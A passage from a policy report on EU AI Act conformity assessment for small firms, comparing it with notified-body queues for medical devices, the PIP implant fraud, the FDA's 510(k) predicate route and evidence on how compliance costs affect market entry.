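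Some checkers also gave wrong answers. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, without distinguishing police use from private use. A chatbot wrongly classed a high-risk system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but classed it correctly when running on GPT-5. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes and could draft much of a small firm's documentation, but they can't supply a threshold that neither the law nor a standard has set.

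Tao and colleagues warn that the checkers may give users a false sense of compliance. A firm could therefore sign an incorrect declaration in good faith.

### How much safety self-declaration loses

Makers of electrical goods and many toys already declare that their own products meet the rules, but inspection results for these goods are easy to misread when judging how well self-declaration works. The 2026 sweep of childcare and gym products, for example, counted listings that lacked required details, but a product can be safe even if its listing lacks an address.

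Laboratory tests come closer to measuring safety, but inspectors usually test products they already suspect. Suppose shops sell 100,000 kinds of toy, of which 5,000 are unsafe. If inspectors test 500 suspicious ones and 200 fail, the failure rate is 40%, although only 5% of the kinds on sale are unsafe.

Even a random sample wouldn't show how many failures an outside assessor would have prevented. A trader who puts the CE mark on an untested toy may be just as willing to ignore a duty to hire a notified body. Comparing self-declared products with certified ones wouldn't show this either, because the law requires notified bodies to assess riskier products. A fair test would compare similar products before and after a change in the required assessment route, or in two countries with different rules.

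AI systems are harder to inspect than toys or kettles. A laboratory can measure whether a kettle leaks current. An authority checking whether a CV-screening tool treats women unfairly would need access to the tool, a large set of applications and some agreement on which applicants were suitable. A firm could also take every step a standard requires to reduce bias and still sell a biased tool. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process more than outcome, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

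### When rivals sign falsely

Weak enforcement also hurts honest small firms. In the earlier example, a €60,000 assessment cost the CV-screening firm €1,500 per customer. A rival of the same size that signs the declaration without doing the assessment can charge each customer that much less, earn the same profit and display the same CE mark.

A false declaration pays if the money saved exceeds the expected loss from getting caught:

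S > p × L

Here S is the yearly saving, p is the chance of getting caught in a year, and L is the loss if caught. For the dishonest 12-person firm, S is €60,000. Suppose it would pay the maximum fine of €45,000 and lose a year's profit of €150,000 from withdrawing the tool. L is then €195,000, so cheating pays unless authorities catch more than about 31% of such firms each year.

A company with a turnover of €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million. If it saves the same €60,000 on one system, a 0.4% chance of paying that fine makes cheating unprofitable. Real fines may be far below the maximum, but the difference between the two firms is large. The lower cap protects small firms from ruinous fines but leaves honest ones more exposed to dishonest rivals of their own size.

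Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, which will give authorities a list of firms that they lack for products such as kettles. Authorities can pick firms from it at random and ask for their technical documentation. Reading a file costs less than testing a product, and a firm that skipped the assessment would struggle to produce a convincing file at short notice. Firms that never register would escape this check, so authorities would also need complaints from customers, applicants and competitors to find them.

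## Whether notified bodies become a bottleneck

Makers of many regulated products, such as diagnostic software, need a certificate from a notified body before their first sale. Makers of biometric systems also need one until standards cover their work. If there are too few assessors, a small firm with a sound product and enough money for the fee could still be unable to sell.

### From application to certificate

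Suppose a ten-person firm makes software that identifies banned fans in stadium camera footage. The software recognises people from a distance, so it is a biometric system. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the conformity assessment procedure for it.

A firm applies to a notified body for an assessment of its quality management system, and makes a second application for the technical documentation. It must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another body. This prevents firms from applying to several bodies at once and choosing the most lenient, but it also means they can wait in only one queue at a time.

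The notified body decides whether the quality system meets Article 17 and then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the firm's training and test data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the firm's own tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means have failed.

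The body issues a certificate if the software meets the requirements, and otherwise refuses and gives detailed reasons. When the training data is at fault, the firm has to retrain the software before applying again. The stadium firm might have to collect new images, repeat its tests and rejoin the queue, with no sales in the meantime.

After certification, the notified body audits the firm periodically and may test the software again. The firm must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the software's purpose. The body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. Annex VII sets no time limit for any of these decisions.

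The European Union's 2026 amendments apply much of this procedure, including data access and audits, to AI in Annex I products such as lifts and medical devices.

### How bodies get their authority and income

In each member state, a notifying authority decides which assessors may do this work. Under the 2026 amendments, an assessor applies using a list of codes. Three codes cover biometrics, 11 cover product laws and eight cover technologies, such as systems that process images or generative AI. An assessor may assess only the types of system it is designated for, so a firm may be able to choose from only some of the assessors.

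Notified bodies rely on fees from providers, which makes it hard for them to build capacity in advance. A body that hires AI specialists earns nothing from their work until providers apply for assessment, and providers can't apply until a member state has designated the body.

### The queue for medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is an example of a new law that sent many firms to notified bodies at once. It took effect in May 2021, demanded stronger clinical evidence and moved many devices into higher risk classes. Notified bodies needed new designations, and only 18 had them in 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* by Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies. By 2025, the number had risen to 52.

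All 52 notified bodies took part in a survey for the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). By 28 February 2026, they had received 31,902 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. The difference of almost 14,000 is not the number of products waiting, because about 9,700 applications were for changes to existing certificates, manufacturers had withdrawn others, and one application can lead to several certificates.

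Even so, the waits are long. About half of the bodies that had certified both a quality system and a product said this took 13 to 18 months after the contract was signed, and another 41% said it took longer. Reaching a contract took less than two months in 65% of cases, but more than six months in about 5%. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) gives a median of about 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. The start-up in the earlier example has enough cash for 12 months, so it would fail well before it got a certificate.

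Makers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. First-time applicants are probably more likely to send incomplete files, so part of the wait may reflect inexperience more than a shortage of assessors.

Notified bodies had refused only 989 applications, about 3%. The 524 reasons they recorded included 156 cases where the product fell outside the body's designation, 131 where the application was incomplete, and only 30 where the body lacked resources. These figures exclude firms that a body turned away before they formally applied, so they probably understate how hard it is to find an assessor.

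A long wait also hurts a newcomer more than an established maker. Makers of many older devices can keep selling them until the end of 2027 or 2028 while they wait for new certificates. A new device can't go on sale without a certificate, and its maker has to wait for the same assessors as companies that already have products on the market. When the Austrian National Public Health Institute surveyed manufacturers in early 2026, only 9% of their applications were for devices that had never had a CE mark.

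### What small device makers report

The manufacturer survey covered 152 makers of medical devices, of which 116 had fewer than 250 employees. Ninety per cent of the 152 had a contract with a notified body for at least some of their devices. Another 7% needed a contract but didn't have one, down from 20% in 2023. Only three makers reported a refusal, although one commented that several bodies had never answered.

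Access therefore seems to have improved, at least for firms still in the market. Team-NB's figures fit this, since about 65% of its members' medical-device clients are micro or small firms and 9% are large.

Even so, 73 of the 152 makers had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. The most common reasons were that a device's revenue didn't justify the cost of getting it approved again (46 makers) and that sales were low (37). Some of the other reasons, such as a product reaching the end of its life, had little to do with regulation.

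The published results combine firms of all sizes, so they give only a range for the share of smaller makers that dropped devices. The share was 32% (37 of 116) if all 36 large makers were among the 73 that dropped devices, and 63% if none were. That range is too wide to show whether small firms cut more products than large ones. The survey also could not include firms that had closed, and it relied partly on trade associations to find respondents.

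The median notified-body fee was €32,500 for a quality system certificate and €50,000 for a product certificate. For a firm with an annual turnover of €1.5 million, the two together would come to 5.5% of turnover, before any staff time. The median yearly fees for keeping both certificates were about €42,000, or another 2.8%.

Medtech Insight's *Study* reports, from MedTech Europe's 2024 survey, that the number of large device makers choosing the EU for their first launch had fallen by 33%, compared with 19% for SMEs. Among makers of diagnostic tests, the falls were 40% and 12%. This suggests that slow assessment does not mainly protect large firms, because if it did, they would have less reason to launch new products elsewhere first. But the fall may be smaller among SMEs only because they had fewer alternatives. A global company can launch in the United States while it waits for a European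 certificate, whereas a small European firm may have no sales staff there and no experience of American rules.

### Whether the shortage is easing

Team-NB reports that the number of conformity assessment staff at its members fell by 8% in 2025, and the number of subcontractors by 21%. It was the first fall in employee numbers in over ten years. A body with more work than it can handle would normally try to hire, so the cuts suggest that some bodies had spare capacity.

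The number of certificates that Team-NB's members had issued under the regulation also grew more slowly, rising by 44% in 2025 after doubling in each of the two previous years. Much of this slowdown reflects the much larger total at the start of 2025, since the bodies added about 4,300 certificates that year, compared with 4,800 in 2024.

The survey of all 52 bodies shows a bigger change in applications. It gives a breakdown that uses a slightly different count, from which the yearly increases are:

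| | New applications | New certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Year to February 2025 | 8,065 | 5,199 |
| Year to February 2026 | 4,409 | 5,833 |

Applications fell by almost half while certificates rose, so the backlog was probably shrinking. A few bodies changed how they count, so the exact figures are unreliable. Makers had also rushed to apply in 2024 because they had to do so by May to keep selling many of their older devices.

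Waiting times haven't improved yet. In October 2025, 36% of notified bodies said that certifying a quality system and a product took more than 18 months, and in February 2026, 41% did. The staff cuts could also be badly timed, because makers of the riskiest older devices need new certificates by the end of 2027 and makers of most others by the end of 2028.

### The medical-device reform

The European Commission proposed a revision of the medical-device rules in December 2025. According to Azamatov and colleagues, the revision would set legal time limits for assessments and let notified bodies review evidence as it arrives for breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions. Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted it.

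Time limits are coming anyway, through a separate regulation that applies from 25 February 2027. Azamatov and colleagues list the maximum for each stage:

| Stage | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days |
| Auditing the quality management system | 120 days |
| Assessing the technical documentation | 90 days |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days |

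The stages add up to 260 days, less than half the median wait that Azamatov and colleagues report. Notified bodies may still interrupt each stage a limited number of times, so the actual wait could be longer.

A small firm would gain a date to show its investors, which may help almost as much as a shorter wait. But the regulation doesn't add assessors. A body that can't meet the limits might turn away applicants whose files look difficult, which would probably hurt inexperienced firms most. From 2028, each body must publish its median time and cost every year, and the share of its work it finished on time, so small firms will be able to compare bodies before choosing one.

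### What the PIP scandal showed

Faster assessment is of little use if the assessor misses a dangerous product. In the best-known European failure, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

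PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, examined the implants' design file and audited the quality management system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, and staff hid the industrial gel before inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Comparing PIP's purchases of medical gel with its implant sales might have exposed the fraud. French health inspectors discovered it in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

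In a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

Assessors paid by the companies they assess have a conflict of interest, because a strict assessor may lose clients to a lenient one. Critics often cite PIP as proof that companies shouldn't pay their own assessors, but the case is weak evidence that payment caused the failure. An assessor paid by the state could also have missed the fraud if it announced its visits and read only the documents PIP chose to show.

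The conflict of interest also depends on how many assessors there are. A maker that waited 18 months for its certificate can't easily threaten to go elsewhere, so a shortage makes it safer for the notified body to be strict. More assessors would shorten the wait but give clients more power. A large company with dozens of certificates would have the most power, since losing it would cost the body far more than losing a firm with one product.

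Notified bodies for medical devices now carry out unannounced audits, and Team-NB lists unsatisfactory ones among the reasons its members withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones. An AI provider could replace its certified model with a cheaper one without telling the assessor, much as the breast-implant maker PIP did with its silicone. A notified body could catch this by running the same test cases, without warning, on the certified model and the one customers use. This would cost much less than a surprise visit to a factory.

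### How many assessors AI will have

Member states have barely begun to designate notified bodies under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, which tracks national implementation, found that by 17 June 2026 only nine member states had named both authorities the Act requires, one of which designates notified bodies.

At least two assessors have prepared to assess biometric systems. DEKRA, a German testing company, says it was the first to be accredited for this work, by the Dutch Accreditation Council. BSI (2026), a certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council on 24 March. Accreditation confirms that an assessor is competent, but a member state must still designate it before its certificates count. It is unclear how many bodies have been designated.

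The Cyber Resilience Act, another new EU law, has had the same problem. It sets security requirements for software and connected products, some of which a notified body must assess. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, member states had designated no notified bodies by 8 September 2026, three months before they were supposed to have enough.

Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, believed a shortage of AI assessors could "massively hinder" the Act. After the 2026 deal to postpone the deadlines, Team-NB complained in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused" for setting up national designation procedures. Its members would earn fees from AI assessments, so they have an interest in faster designation, but the small number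 of authorities supports their complaint.

The amendments offer a temporary solution for Annex I products. For example, a body that already assesses medical devices or lifts may also assess the AI in them if its independence, competence and staffing were tested against the AI Act's conditions as part of its existing designation. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once and can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

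That date falls awkwardly among the others:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Biometric systems need an assessment |
| 31 December 2027 | The riskiest older medical devices need new certificates |
| 28 January 2028 | Existing bodies must have applied for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in Annex I products needs an assessment |
| 31 December 2028 | Most other older medical devices need new certificates |

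The preamble to the amendments describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end six months before assessments of Annex I products become compulsory. The article itself only requires bodies to apply by the January 2028 date. If a body loses its power while its application is pending, makers could lose their assessor when they need one. Device bodies will be recertifying older products at the same time.

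Biometric firms can't use the temporary solution. Many device assessments take 13 to 18 months. If biometric assessments took as long, a firm would have had to sign a contract by early November 2026 for a 13-month assessment, or by early June for an 18-month one, to have its certificate by 2 December 2027. AI assessments may be quicker, since most won't involve clinical evidence, but nobody has completed one under the Act.

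A delay would hurt newcomers most, because the grace period protects companies that already sell a biometric system. If the stadium firm hasn't launched by the deadline, it would have to wait while its established rivals kept selling systems that no notified body had checked.

Notified bodies for medical devices give a rough idea of how many assessors AI would need. In 2025, Team-NB's members added about 4,800 certificates for devices and diagnostic tests, with the equivalent of about 4,100 full-time assessors, including contractors. That is little more than one certificate per assessor, although they also handle changes, audits and other certification work. At that rate, certifying 100 AI systems a year would take more than 80 assessors.

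The AI Office is newly responsible for systems from some platforms and model developers, but this won't add assessment capacity because notified bodies will still do the assessments. The Commission can take the work away immediately if a body does it badly. The provider still pays the body but apparently no longer chooses it, which should reduce the pressure on the body to be lenient. Few small firms will fall under this arrangement, and the rest will compete for the same assessors.

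Harmonised standards could relieve the pressure on biometric firms faster than new assessors could, because firms that apply them fully can leave the queue.

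## Whether comparison with an existing product favours followers

Europe's biometric providers need outside assessors largely because there is not yet a harmonised standard for what the AI Act requires of their products. American makers of medical devices can often enter the market without such a standard by showing that their device is as safe and effective as one legally on sale, even if nobody has settled how safe that kind of device should be. This helps a small firm joining an established market. A firm with a truly new device has nothing to compare it with, and rivals can later compare their own devices with that one.

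### How the FDA compares two devices

Suppose a small firm makes software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) describes the decision in order:

1. The firm names a predicate. This can be a device that the FDA has already cleared through 510(k), one that it has placed in its low- or moderate-risk class, or one on sale before 28 May 1976 that doesn't need full approval.
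2. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. The patients or diseases may differ somewhat.
3. It compares the technology. A difference counts if it is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features. If there is none, the devices are substantially equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, the FDA decides whether the difference raises a different question of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the comparison fails.
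5. If it doesn't, the firm's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A new kind of neural network would probably pass the fourth step, because the main question is still how many strokes the software misses. Software that also chose a drug dose would probably fail it. For the fifth step, the firm might submit software validation and tests on stored scans. The FDA says 510(k) submissions don't usually include clinical data.

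The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports that only about 15% of submissions for moderate- and high-risk devices in the 2005–2007 financial years involved new technological characteristics. The FDA cleared about 90% of submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices.

### What a firm pays without a predicate

A maker with no predicate can file a De Novo request if its device poses a low or moderate risk. The maker must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective under the controls the FDA would apply to that type of device. If the FDA agrees, other makers can then cite the device as a predicate. High-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need premarket approval, for which each maker submits its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies.

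The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the fees that apply until 30 September 2027:

| Route | When a maker uses it | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A suitable predicate exists | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | No predicate, low or moderate risk | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Firms with annual sales of up to $100 million can qualify for the lower rates. For a firm with annual sales of $1.5 million, the 510(k) fee is 0.5% of that amount, the De Novo fee is 3.2% and the premarket approval fee is 10.6%. According to Lachman Consultants' *FY 2026 MDUFA Fees* (2025), firms with receipts under $30 million may also get a fee waiver for their first premarket application.

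Most device makers also pay $13,785 a year to register, almost twice what a small firm pays for a 510(k) review. Small firms pay the same registration fee, though after the first year the FDA may waive it for those in financial hardship. Small foreign firms may soon pay more, because a draft fee agreement for 2028–2032 would limit small-business waivers to American firms, according to MedTech Dive.

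### Why it can pay to go second

A follower saves more than the difference in fees. The pioneer has to work out which tests will satisfy the FDA, run them, and answer questions that no earlier maker has faced. The follower can rely on the FDA's decision about the first device without repeating that work or getting the pioneer's permission. The pioneer gets some time alone on the market in return for the extra expense.

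Suppose going first costs C more than going second, and a firm earns m more per month while it has no rival. Going first is worthwhile only if the firm has the market to itself for T months, where

m × T > C

If going first costs $1.5 million more than following, and earns an extra $50,000 for each month without a rival, the pioneer needs more than 30 months alone to come out ahead. If a rival arrives after 20 months, the pioneer ends up $500,000 worse off than if another firm had gone first. When every firm expects this, they may all wait, and the product may never appear. An easier comparison route lowers the cost of following, but it also shortens the pioneer's time alone.

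The pioneer keeps some advantages. It can use its own device as the predicate for its next version, and hospitals that have trained staff on the first product may not want to switch.

### How much longer pioneers wait

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured how long the FDA took to review 847 high-risk devices submitted for premarket approval between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 product codes, the FDA's narrow device categories. The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the first device submitted after its approval. Among later entrants, the order of entry made no clear difference to review time. Stern later published the work as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), with the same main estimates.

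Stern estimated that the delay cost at least $6.7 million, about 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The average pioneer then had the market to itself for 3.8 years. New drugs showed the opposite pattern, with review time rising by about 2% for each later place in the order of entry.

Premarket approval doesn't work by comparison, so these followers weren't relying on a predicate. Stern used heart devices to test whether followers were approved faster because the FDA had grown familiar with the technology. The test was possible because the FDA sometimes creates a new category for a device whose technology it already knows, as it did for implanted defibrillators with two electrodes instead of one. After Stern accounted for familiarity, the first device in a new category still took five to seven months longer to approve, and being first with a technology made no measurable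 difference of its own.

Written instructions seemed to matter more. Stern studied four groups of heart devices for which the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would evaluate them. Approval times fell by 6.1 months, or 41%, relative to similar devices without such guidance. The size of the effect is uncertain, because only 15 of the 64 approvals came after the guidance and the FDA may have written it for devices it was already learning to review faster. If the guidance did shorten approval times, much of the pioneer's penalty comes from not knowing what to submit, and a regulator can reduce it without lowering its requirements.

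### Whether small firms avoid going first

Stern also found that, among heart devices, small independent firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on how strictly Stern defined such firms. The difference passed a lenient test of statistical significance under only two of the three definitions. The pattern fits the idea that firms with little cash avoid the longer wait, but it comes from one medical specialty.

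More recent figures for moderate-risk devices show the opposite pattern. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* reports that 51% of 510(k) submitters in the 2025 financial year qualified as small businesses, compared with 81% of De Novo submitters. If the cost of going first kept small firms away, their share should be lower among De Novo submitters. Large companies may prefer modest improvements that they can clear by comparison, or may buy a start-up after its device is authorised. The figures leave out firms that gave up before applying, and they count a company with sales of $90 million as small. Even so, they are a good reason not to extend Stern's finding from high-risk devices to all new ones.

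Another chapter of Stern's thesis hints that established companies value another company going first. At 110 FDA advisory meetings on new drugs and devices, experts with recent financial ties to industry were about 18% more likely to vote for a new device. The effect came from experts with ties to a competitor of the applicant, not to the applicant. A competitor planning to follow would benefit from the approval. But Stern notes that people who are optimistic about medical technology may simply be more likely both to accept industry money and to vote for new devices.

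### What a chain of comparisons can hide

Comparison with an existing product is only as reliable as the assessment of that product. The Institute of Medicine, which reviewed 510(k) at the FDA's request, objected that the predicate may be a device "whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed". Each cleared device can serve as the predicate for another, and these chains go back to devices on sale in 1976, which no federal regulator had checked beforehand. The FDA's records were too poor to trace the chains.

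Makers don't have to choose the best predicate. They can cite a discontinued one unless the FDA has banned it or had it removed for breaking the law. The FDA estimated that 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available.

Small losses can add up along a chain. Suppose the original stroke software finds 90% of strokes, and the FDA treats a new product as equivalent if it comes within two percentage points of its predicate. If each new product is two points worse than its predicate, the fifth could reach the market finding only 80% of strokes. It would miss twice as many as the original, even though each comparison looked reasonable. Quality can also rise along a chain, because the law lets a new device be better than its predicate.

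An internal FDA analysis found that devices whose makers cited more than five predicates had a higher average rate of reported harm. This may reflect drift, but a complicated device could both need more predicates and go wrong more often.

### The dispute over recalls

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that this kind of review cannot ensure that devices are safe and effective, and that the United States should replace it. Shapiro, a medical device lawyer, rejected that conclusion in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), and also disputed a 2011 study by Zuckerman and colleagues that linked 510(k) devices to a disproportionate share of the most serious recalls.

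Recall counts are hard to interpret because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves. In the 2013 financial year it issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals. Suppose 75 of the cleared devices and 25 of the approved ones later had a serious recall. Cleared devices would account for three-quarters of the recalls, but an approved device would be about 22 times as likely to have one. Neither figure shows which review works better, because premarket approval covers the most dangerous devices. Rogers came closer to a fair test by studying device types that the FDA moved to a lower class, and found no rise in severe adverse events.

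Shapiro also argues that comparison is practical for a regulator. In 1976 Congress expected the FDA to write performance standards for moderate-risk devices and to put most new types through full approval. The FDA took 14 years just to classify the existing types, and it issued very few standards. Comparison let it review thousands of products without first writing a standard for each. This is a strong argument in favour of the route for small firms, given how long Europe's AI providers have waited for standards. It doesn't answer the Institute's objection, though, because a practical route can still pass on the faults of a badly tested predicate.

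### How makers of AI devices use the route

Nearly every AI-enabled medical device in the United States has come through 510(k). IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization* counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list on 5 September 2026, of which 1,553 had used 510(k). The other 61, including 40 that used De Novo, are too few for a useful comparison of recall rates between routes.

The public evidence behind these devices is often thin. RAPS (2025) reports that Siontis and colleagues examined all 903 AI devices listed by August 2024 and found gaps in the clinical validation data. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Regulation* summarises an audit of 691 devices that found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes and patient outcomes. The FDA may have seen more than it published, so these gaps don't prove that makers skipped the tests. But they make it harder for a hospital to judge an unfamiliar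 supplier, and for a newcomer to learn which tests the FDA accepted from an earlier maker.

Software changes more often than most devices. If a small firm retrained its stroke software four times a year and each change were large enough to need a new 510(k), it would pay $28,652 a year in fees and wait for four reviews. The FDA now lets makers agree a plan in advance that describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what results they will accept. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

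According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 10.2% of new AI clearances included a plan for future changes by 2025. The AI Act similarly treats changes that a provider planned at its first assessment. Such plans can also limit drift if each update must meet a fixed performance level rather than just match the previous version. They help least when a young firm can't yet predict how its product will develop.

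### What the FDA is considering for general models

None of the AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Devices that use these technologies fit the 510(k) test badly. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that they may accept open-ended requests, answer similar prompts differently, and change when another company updates the underlying model.

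On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the discussion paper is not guidance and contains 26 questions, some about "foundation model device master files". A foundation model is a general model that other firms build products on. Its developer could give the FDA confidential information about the model in a master file, and device makers could refer to that information in their own submissions.

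Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA as saying that it would evaluate the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone". The FDA is therefore considering whether makers could reuse evidence about a base model, but it is not proposing to clear a product because it resembles that model.

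### Whether a fine-tuned model could rely on its base model

The AI Act has no comparison route either, so applying the 510(k) steps to a general model is hypothetical. For the twelve-person firm that fine-tuned an open language model to rank job applicants, the first problem would be that the base model has never gone through a conformity assessment, because the Act gives general-purpose models separate duties.

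An assessed base model would still make a poor predicate for the firm's tool, because their intended uses differ. People use the base model to write emails, translate text and produce code, whereas the tool ranks applicants. The base model's tests might show that it resists hacking or rarely gives dangerous advice, but not whether the tool treats women fairly. Fine-tuning may also have changed behaviour that those tests covered.

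An assessed CV-screening tool from another firm would be a better predicate. The new firm could then use the base model's file as supporting evidence, for example on cybersecurity. The next step would be to decide whether any difference between the two tools raised a new safety question:

| Difference from the predicate tool | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Its training data includes newer applications for the same jobs | No new question |
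| It also reads CVs in a second language | Probably no new question, but the firm needs test results in that language |
| It runs on a different base model | Probably no new question, but the predicate's test results can't stand in for new ones |
| It also scores recorded interviews | A new question, because accents, faces or disabilities could affect the score |
| It rejects applicants without human review | A new question, because nobody can correct a mistake before it does harm |

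The answers are fairly clear because the tool does one job. A general assistant has so many possible uses that a developer and a regulator might never agree on which questions are new.

Comparison with an existing product would appeal to a small firm mainly because it would provide a threshold that the law doesn't. In an earlier example, a tool recognised 84% of suitable men and 79% of suitable women, and its maker couldn't tell whether the five-point gap was acceptable. If an assessor had already accepted a tool with the same gap, a follower could pass by matching it. But the follower would then repeat the bias without anyone having had to decide whether a five-point gap was fair.

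### Who would control the predicate's evidence

A 510(k) follower benefits from the FDA's earlier decision but does not get the pioneer's data. Each maker either publishes a summary of its submission or promises to supply supporting information within 30 days of a request. The Institute of Medicine found that summaries often lacked important details. A follower may therefore have to obtain the predicate and test both devices side by side.

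Makers of physical devices can usually buy a rival's product and test it against their own. Makers of AI tools may not be able to do this, because the rival's terms of service may forbid such testing or the rival may have replaced the version that passed assessment. Openly available models avoid both problems, since anyone can download a particular version and keep it. They would make unusually good reference products, but their developers would earn nothing when other firms relied on the evidence they had produced.

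Master files would give the developer of a base model more control. If referring to the file required the developer's permission, a developer that also sold a hiring tool could refuse a small competitor or charge it a high price. Publishing the whole file would prevent this, but then rivals could use the evidence for free and the developer would have less reason to produce it.

The developer could instead charge every firm the same fee. Suppose the evidence costs €2 million, more than the twelve-person firm's annual turnover. Each firm would pay €40,000 if 50 firms build on the model, but €400,000 if only five do. Small firms would therefore benefit mainly by building on models that many others already use.

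## Whether compliance costs have changed the number of firms

The best evidence on whether compliance costs keep firms out of a market comes from outside AI. Economists have measured what happened when the United States relaxed its checks on some medical devices and when the EU tightened its privacy law in 2018. The device checks are closer to conformity assessment because they come before sale. The privacy evidence covers many software firms under an EU law, but that law imposes a different kind of duty.

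### When the FDA relaxed its checks

The FDA sorts types of medical device into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, most Class II devices go through 510(k), and makers of most Class I devices only have to register. In a 2010 industry survey, the average reported cost of meeting the FDA's requirements was about $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

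In the reclassifications Rogers studied, the FDA moved twelve device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses and artificial blood vessels, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. A larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I in the 1990s.

Because the whole industry was growing, Rogers took the change in the number of firms for each reclassified device type and subtracted the change for similar types that stayed in their class. Extended-wear lenses, which remained in Class III, are a natural comparison for daily-wear lenses, for example. The main estimates use comparison devices that had similar levels of innovation before the reclassification, and two other comparison groups serve as a check.

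This method could mislead if the FDA relaxed its rules just as a technology was taking off. But the FDA took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses, largely because the key data were in manufacturers' confidential applications, so the timing had little to do with any breakthrough. The two groups also followed similar trends in the decade before the changes. Rogers left out cases where manufacturers had petitioned for a lighter class. Patenting rose more than twice as much in those cases, perhaps because firms petition when they have a product ready.

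| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 141% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | Up 315% | No data, since most Class I makers submit nothing |
| New firms | Up 600% | Up 72%, counting new firms that patent |
| Established device firms entering the category | Up about 490% | No clear change |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
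| Reports of serious harm | No consistent change, but hospitalisations rose in the main comparison | Down |

The 600% rise starts from a very low base. Before the change, a Class III device type attracted 0.07 new firms a year, or one every 14 years. Afterwards it attracted about one every two years. Over a decade, that is roughly four extra new firms per device type, along with about 14 extra firms that already sold other devices. New firms made up 20% of entrants before the change and about 23% afterwards, so the lighter rules let in many more firms of both kinds without changing the mix much.

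Experience with the regulator made a larger difference. Submissions rose by about 850% among the quarter of firms with the least experience with FDA reviews, compared with about 50% among the most experienced quarter. Inexperienced firms started from fewer submissions, which inflates their percentage, but the gap still supports the complaint that established firms gain from knowing how to comply.

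The evidence on firm size is weaker. Patenting rose most among the smallest third of firms, but Rogers could measure size only for publicly traded companies, which are unlikely to include a twelve-person firm. The new firms do seem to have been independent. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants that Rogers checked, only one was a subsidiary, and other companies bought only two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

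Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules applied, probably partly because firms had finished devices waiting, some of them already on sale in Europe. Patents rose more slowly and stayed high, which suggests that firms also began new research.

The results for Class I need more caution. The 72% rise counts new firms filing patents, some of which may never have sold a device. The price estimate covers 15 device types and measures what insurers and patients paid for whole procedures, not what hospitals paid for devices. It is also on a logarithmic scale, and converts to a fall of about 27%. When professional medical coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures, the fall was about 13%.

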